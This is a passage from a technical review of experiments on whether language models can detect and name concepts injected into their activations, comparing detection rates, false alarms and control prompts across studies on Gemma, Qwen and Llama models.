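| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B, by layer | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, by layer | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | The same, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
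| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 8B | 61.3% | 4.7% | 0 of 151 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, explanatory document | 39.9% | – | 0.8% |

Reported detection rates for Gemma 3 27B are 10.8%, 44.7% and 63.8%, so these figures depend on the prompt, the injection strength and the model's tendency to refuse, as well as on any ability to detect injections. Qwen2.5 Coder's probability of answering yes when there was an injection was 0.3% until Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states. A similar document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate. Even with no false alarms in 30 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%.

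Injection can make a model more likely to answer "yes" even to unrelated questions, which can be mistaken for detection, especially in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection raised the score for "yes" just as much when the model was asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese as when it was asked about an injected thought. Larger models do better on simple factual questions, but not on every control. Lederman and Mahowald found that, at one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than it did either of these.

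#### Detection without content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer and correct ones later, at about word 43 when the injection was at layer 35. The wrong guesses generally did not resemble the injected concept, though we would expect them to if the models could read the vector.

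Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B uses separate mechanisms to detect an injected vector and to name its concept. For detection, features soon after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that produce a default "no". Naming depends mostly on later layers. Qwen3-VL 8B is an extreme case of this split, since it often detects the injection but almost never names the concept correctly.

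A model may pass the detection test without being able to tell an injection from unusual text. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' summary of *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), models that pass the test can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to the input.

### Separating explanation from steered output

A model may name an injected concept without interpreting the vector, because a vector that pushes it to write "bread" will often produce "bread" whatever the question was. Macar and colleagues say this is unsurprising when the vector is injected in a late layer, so they concentrate on detection.

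As a control, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected a concept into Gemma 3 27B and asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma named the concept in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts and counted only exact matches. Of the five models that could follow the control prompt, only Gemma did better on the question about injected thoughts. Qwen3.5 4B scored 21.3% on the control and 0.7% on that question.

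Gemma's result is the best evidence that asking about the injection adds something to steering. But the control used only one wording, and wording can matter a great deal. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen, without any injection, gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word and 2.1% when asked for the first word that comes to mind. Another neutral question might let the vector influence the answer more easily, so the control needs several.

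A second approach is to stop the injection before the answer begins. When Lederman and Mahowald did this, detection barely changed. Mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections at layer 50 and above, which suggests that continued steering had produced many of the names. Mentions did not drop significantly for injections at layers 20 to 40, where enough of the vector's content had evidently reached the rest of the model that it could still name the concept.

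Self-explanation with a placeholder already has this design. The design weakens the vector's direct effect on the answer but doesn't remove it, because attention can still copy the vector to the position where the answer starts. The repeat prompt offers the least protection, because the word the vector promotes is also the expected answer.

Other experiments ask for an answer that the vector should not itself make more likely. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens and asked the model which token it was, if any. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer the position from steered text it had already written. Average accuracy on injected trials ranged from 44% for Llama 3.1 8B to 66% for Gemma 3 12B, against 10% for guessing among the positions. Random directions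 of equal length scored below chance. The 300 concepts used were those that worked best in calibration, so typical concepts would do worse. Llama also chose a position in 37% of trials with no injection. The results show that a model can locate a vector, but the task doesn't test whether the model knows what the vector means.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested content in a similar way. After removing the vector, they gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and compared the probabilities of the digits. There is no reason to expect a vector for death to promote the digit 4 directly. Under the best of 24 prompts, the correct digit had the highest probability in 89% of cases for death and 99.9% for programming, but never for cats or bread. These results come from layer 62 of 64, and the signal weakened before the final output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that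 the results show only that the concept persists in the model's activations, which doesn't require the model to recognise it as injected.

Much of this matters less to someone who only wants a label. If a vector makes the model write about bread, that is good evidence about the vector, whether or not the model interpreted it. Whether the model interpreted the vector becomes important when its answer is supposed to reveal something that steering doesn't, such as an unintended part of a mixture.

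One could test for that by forbidding the obvious words, as in the Taboo baseline. The model would describe the placeholder without using the concept's name or any of the tokens that the vector most strongly promotes, and a second model would guess the concept from the description. Steering alone could still produce words like "flour" and "oven", so the second model should also guess from ordinary steered text with the same words removed. The explanation adds something only if it leads to more correct guesses than that text. This may be difficult, since 86% of the concepts could be identified from steered output in the test by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, although that test didn't forbid any words.
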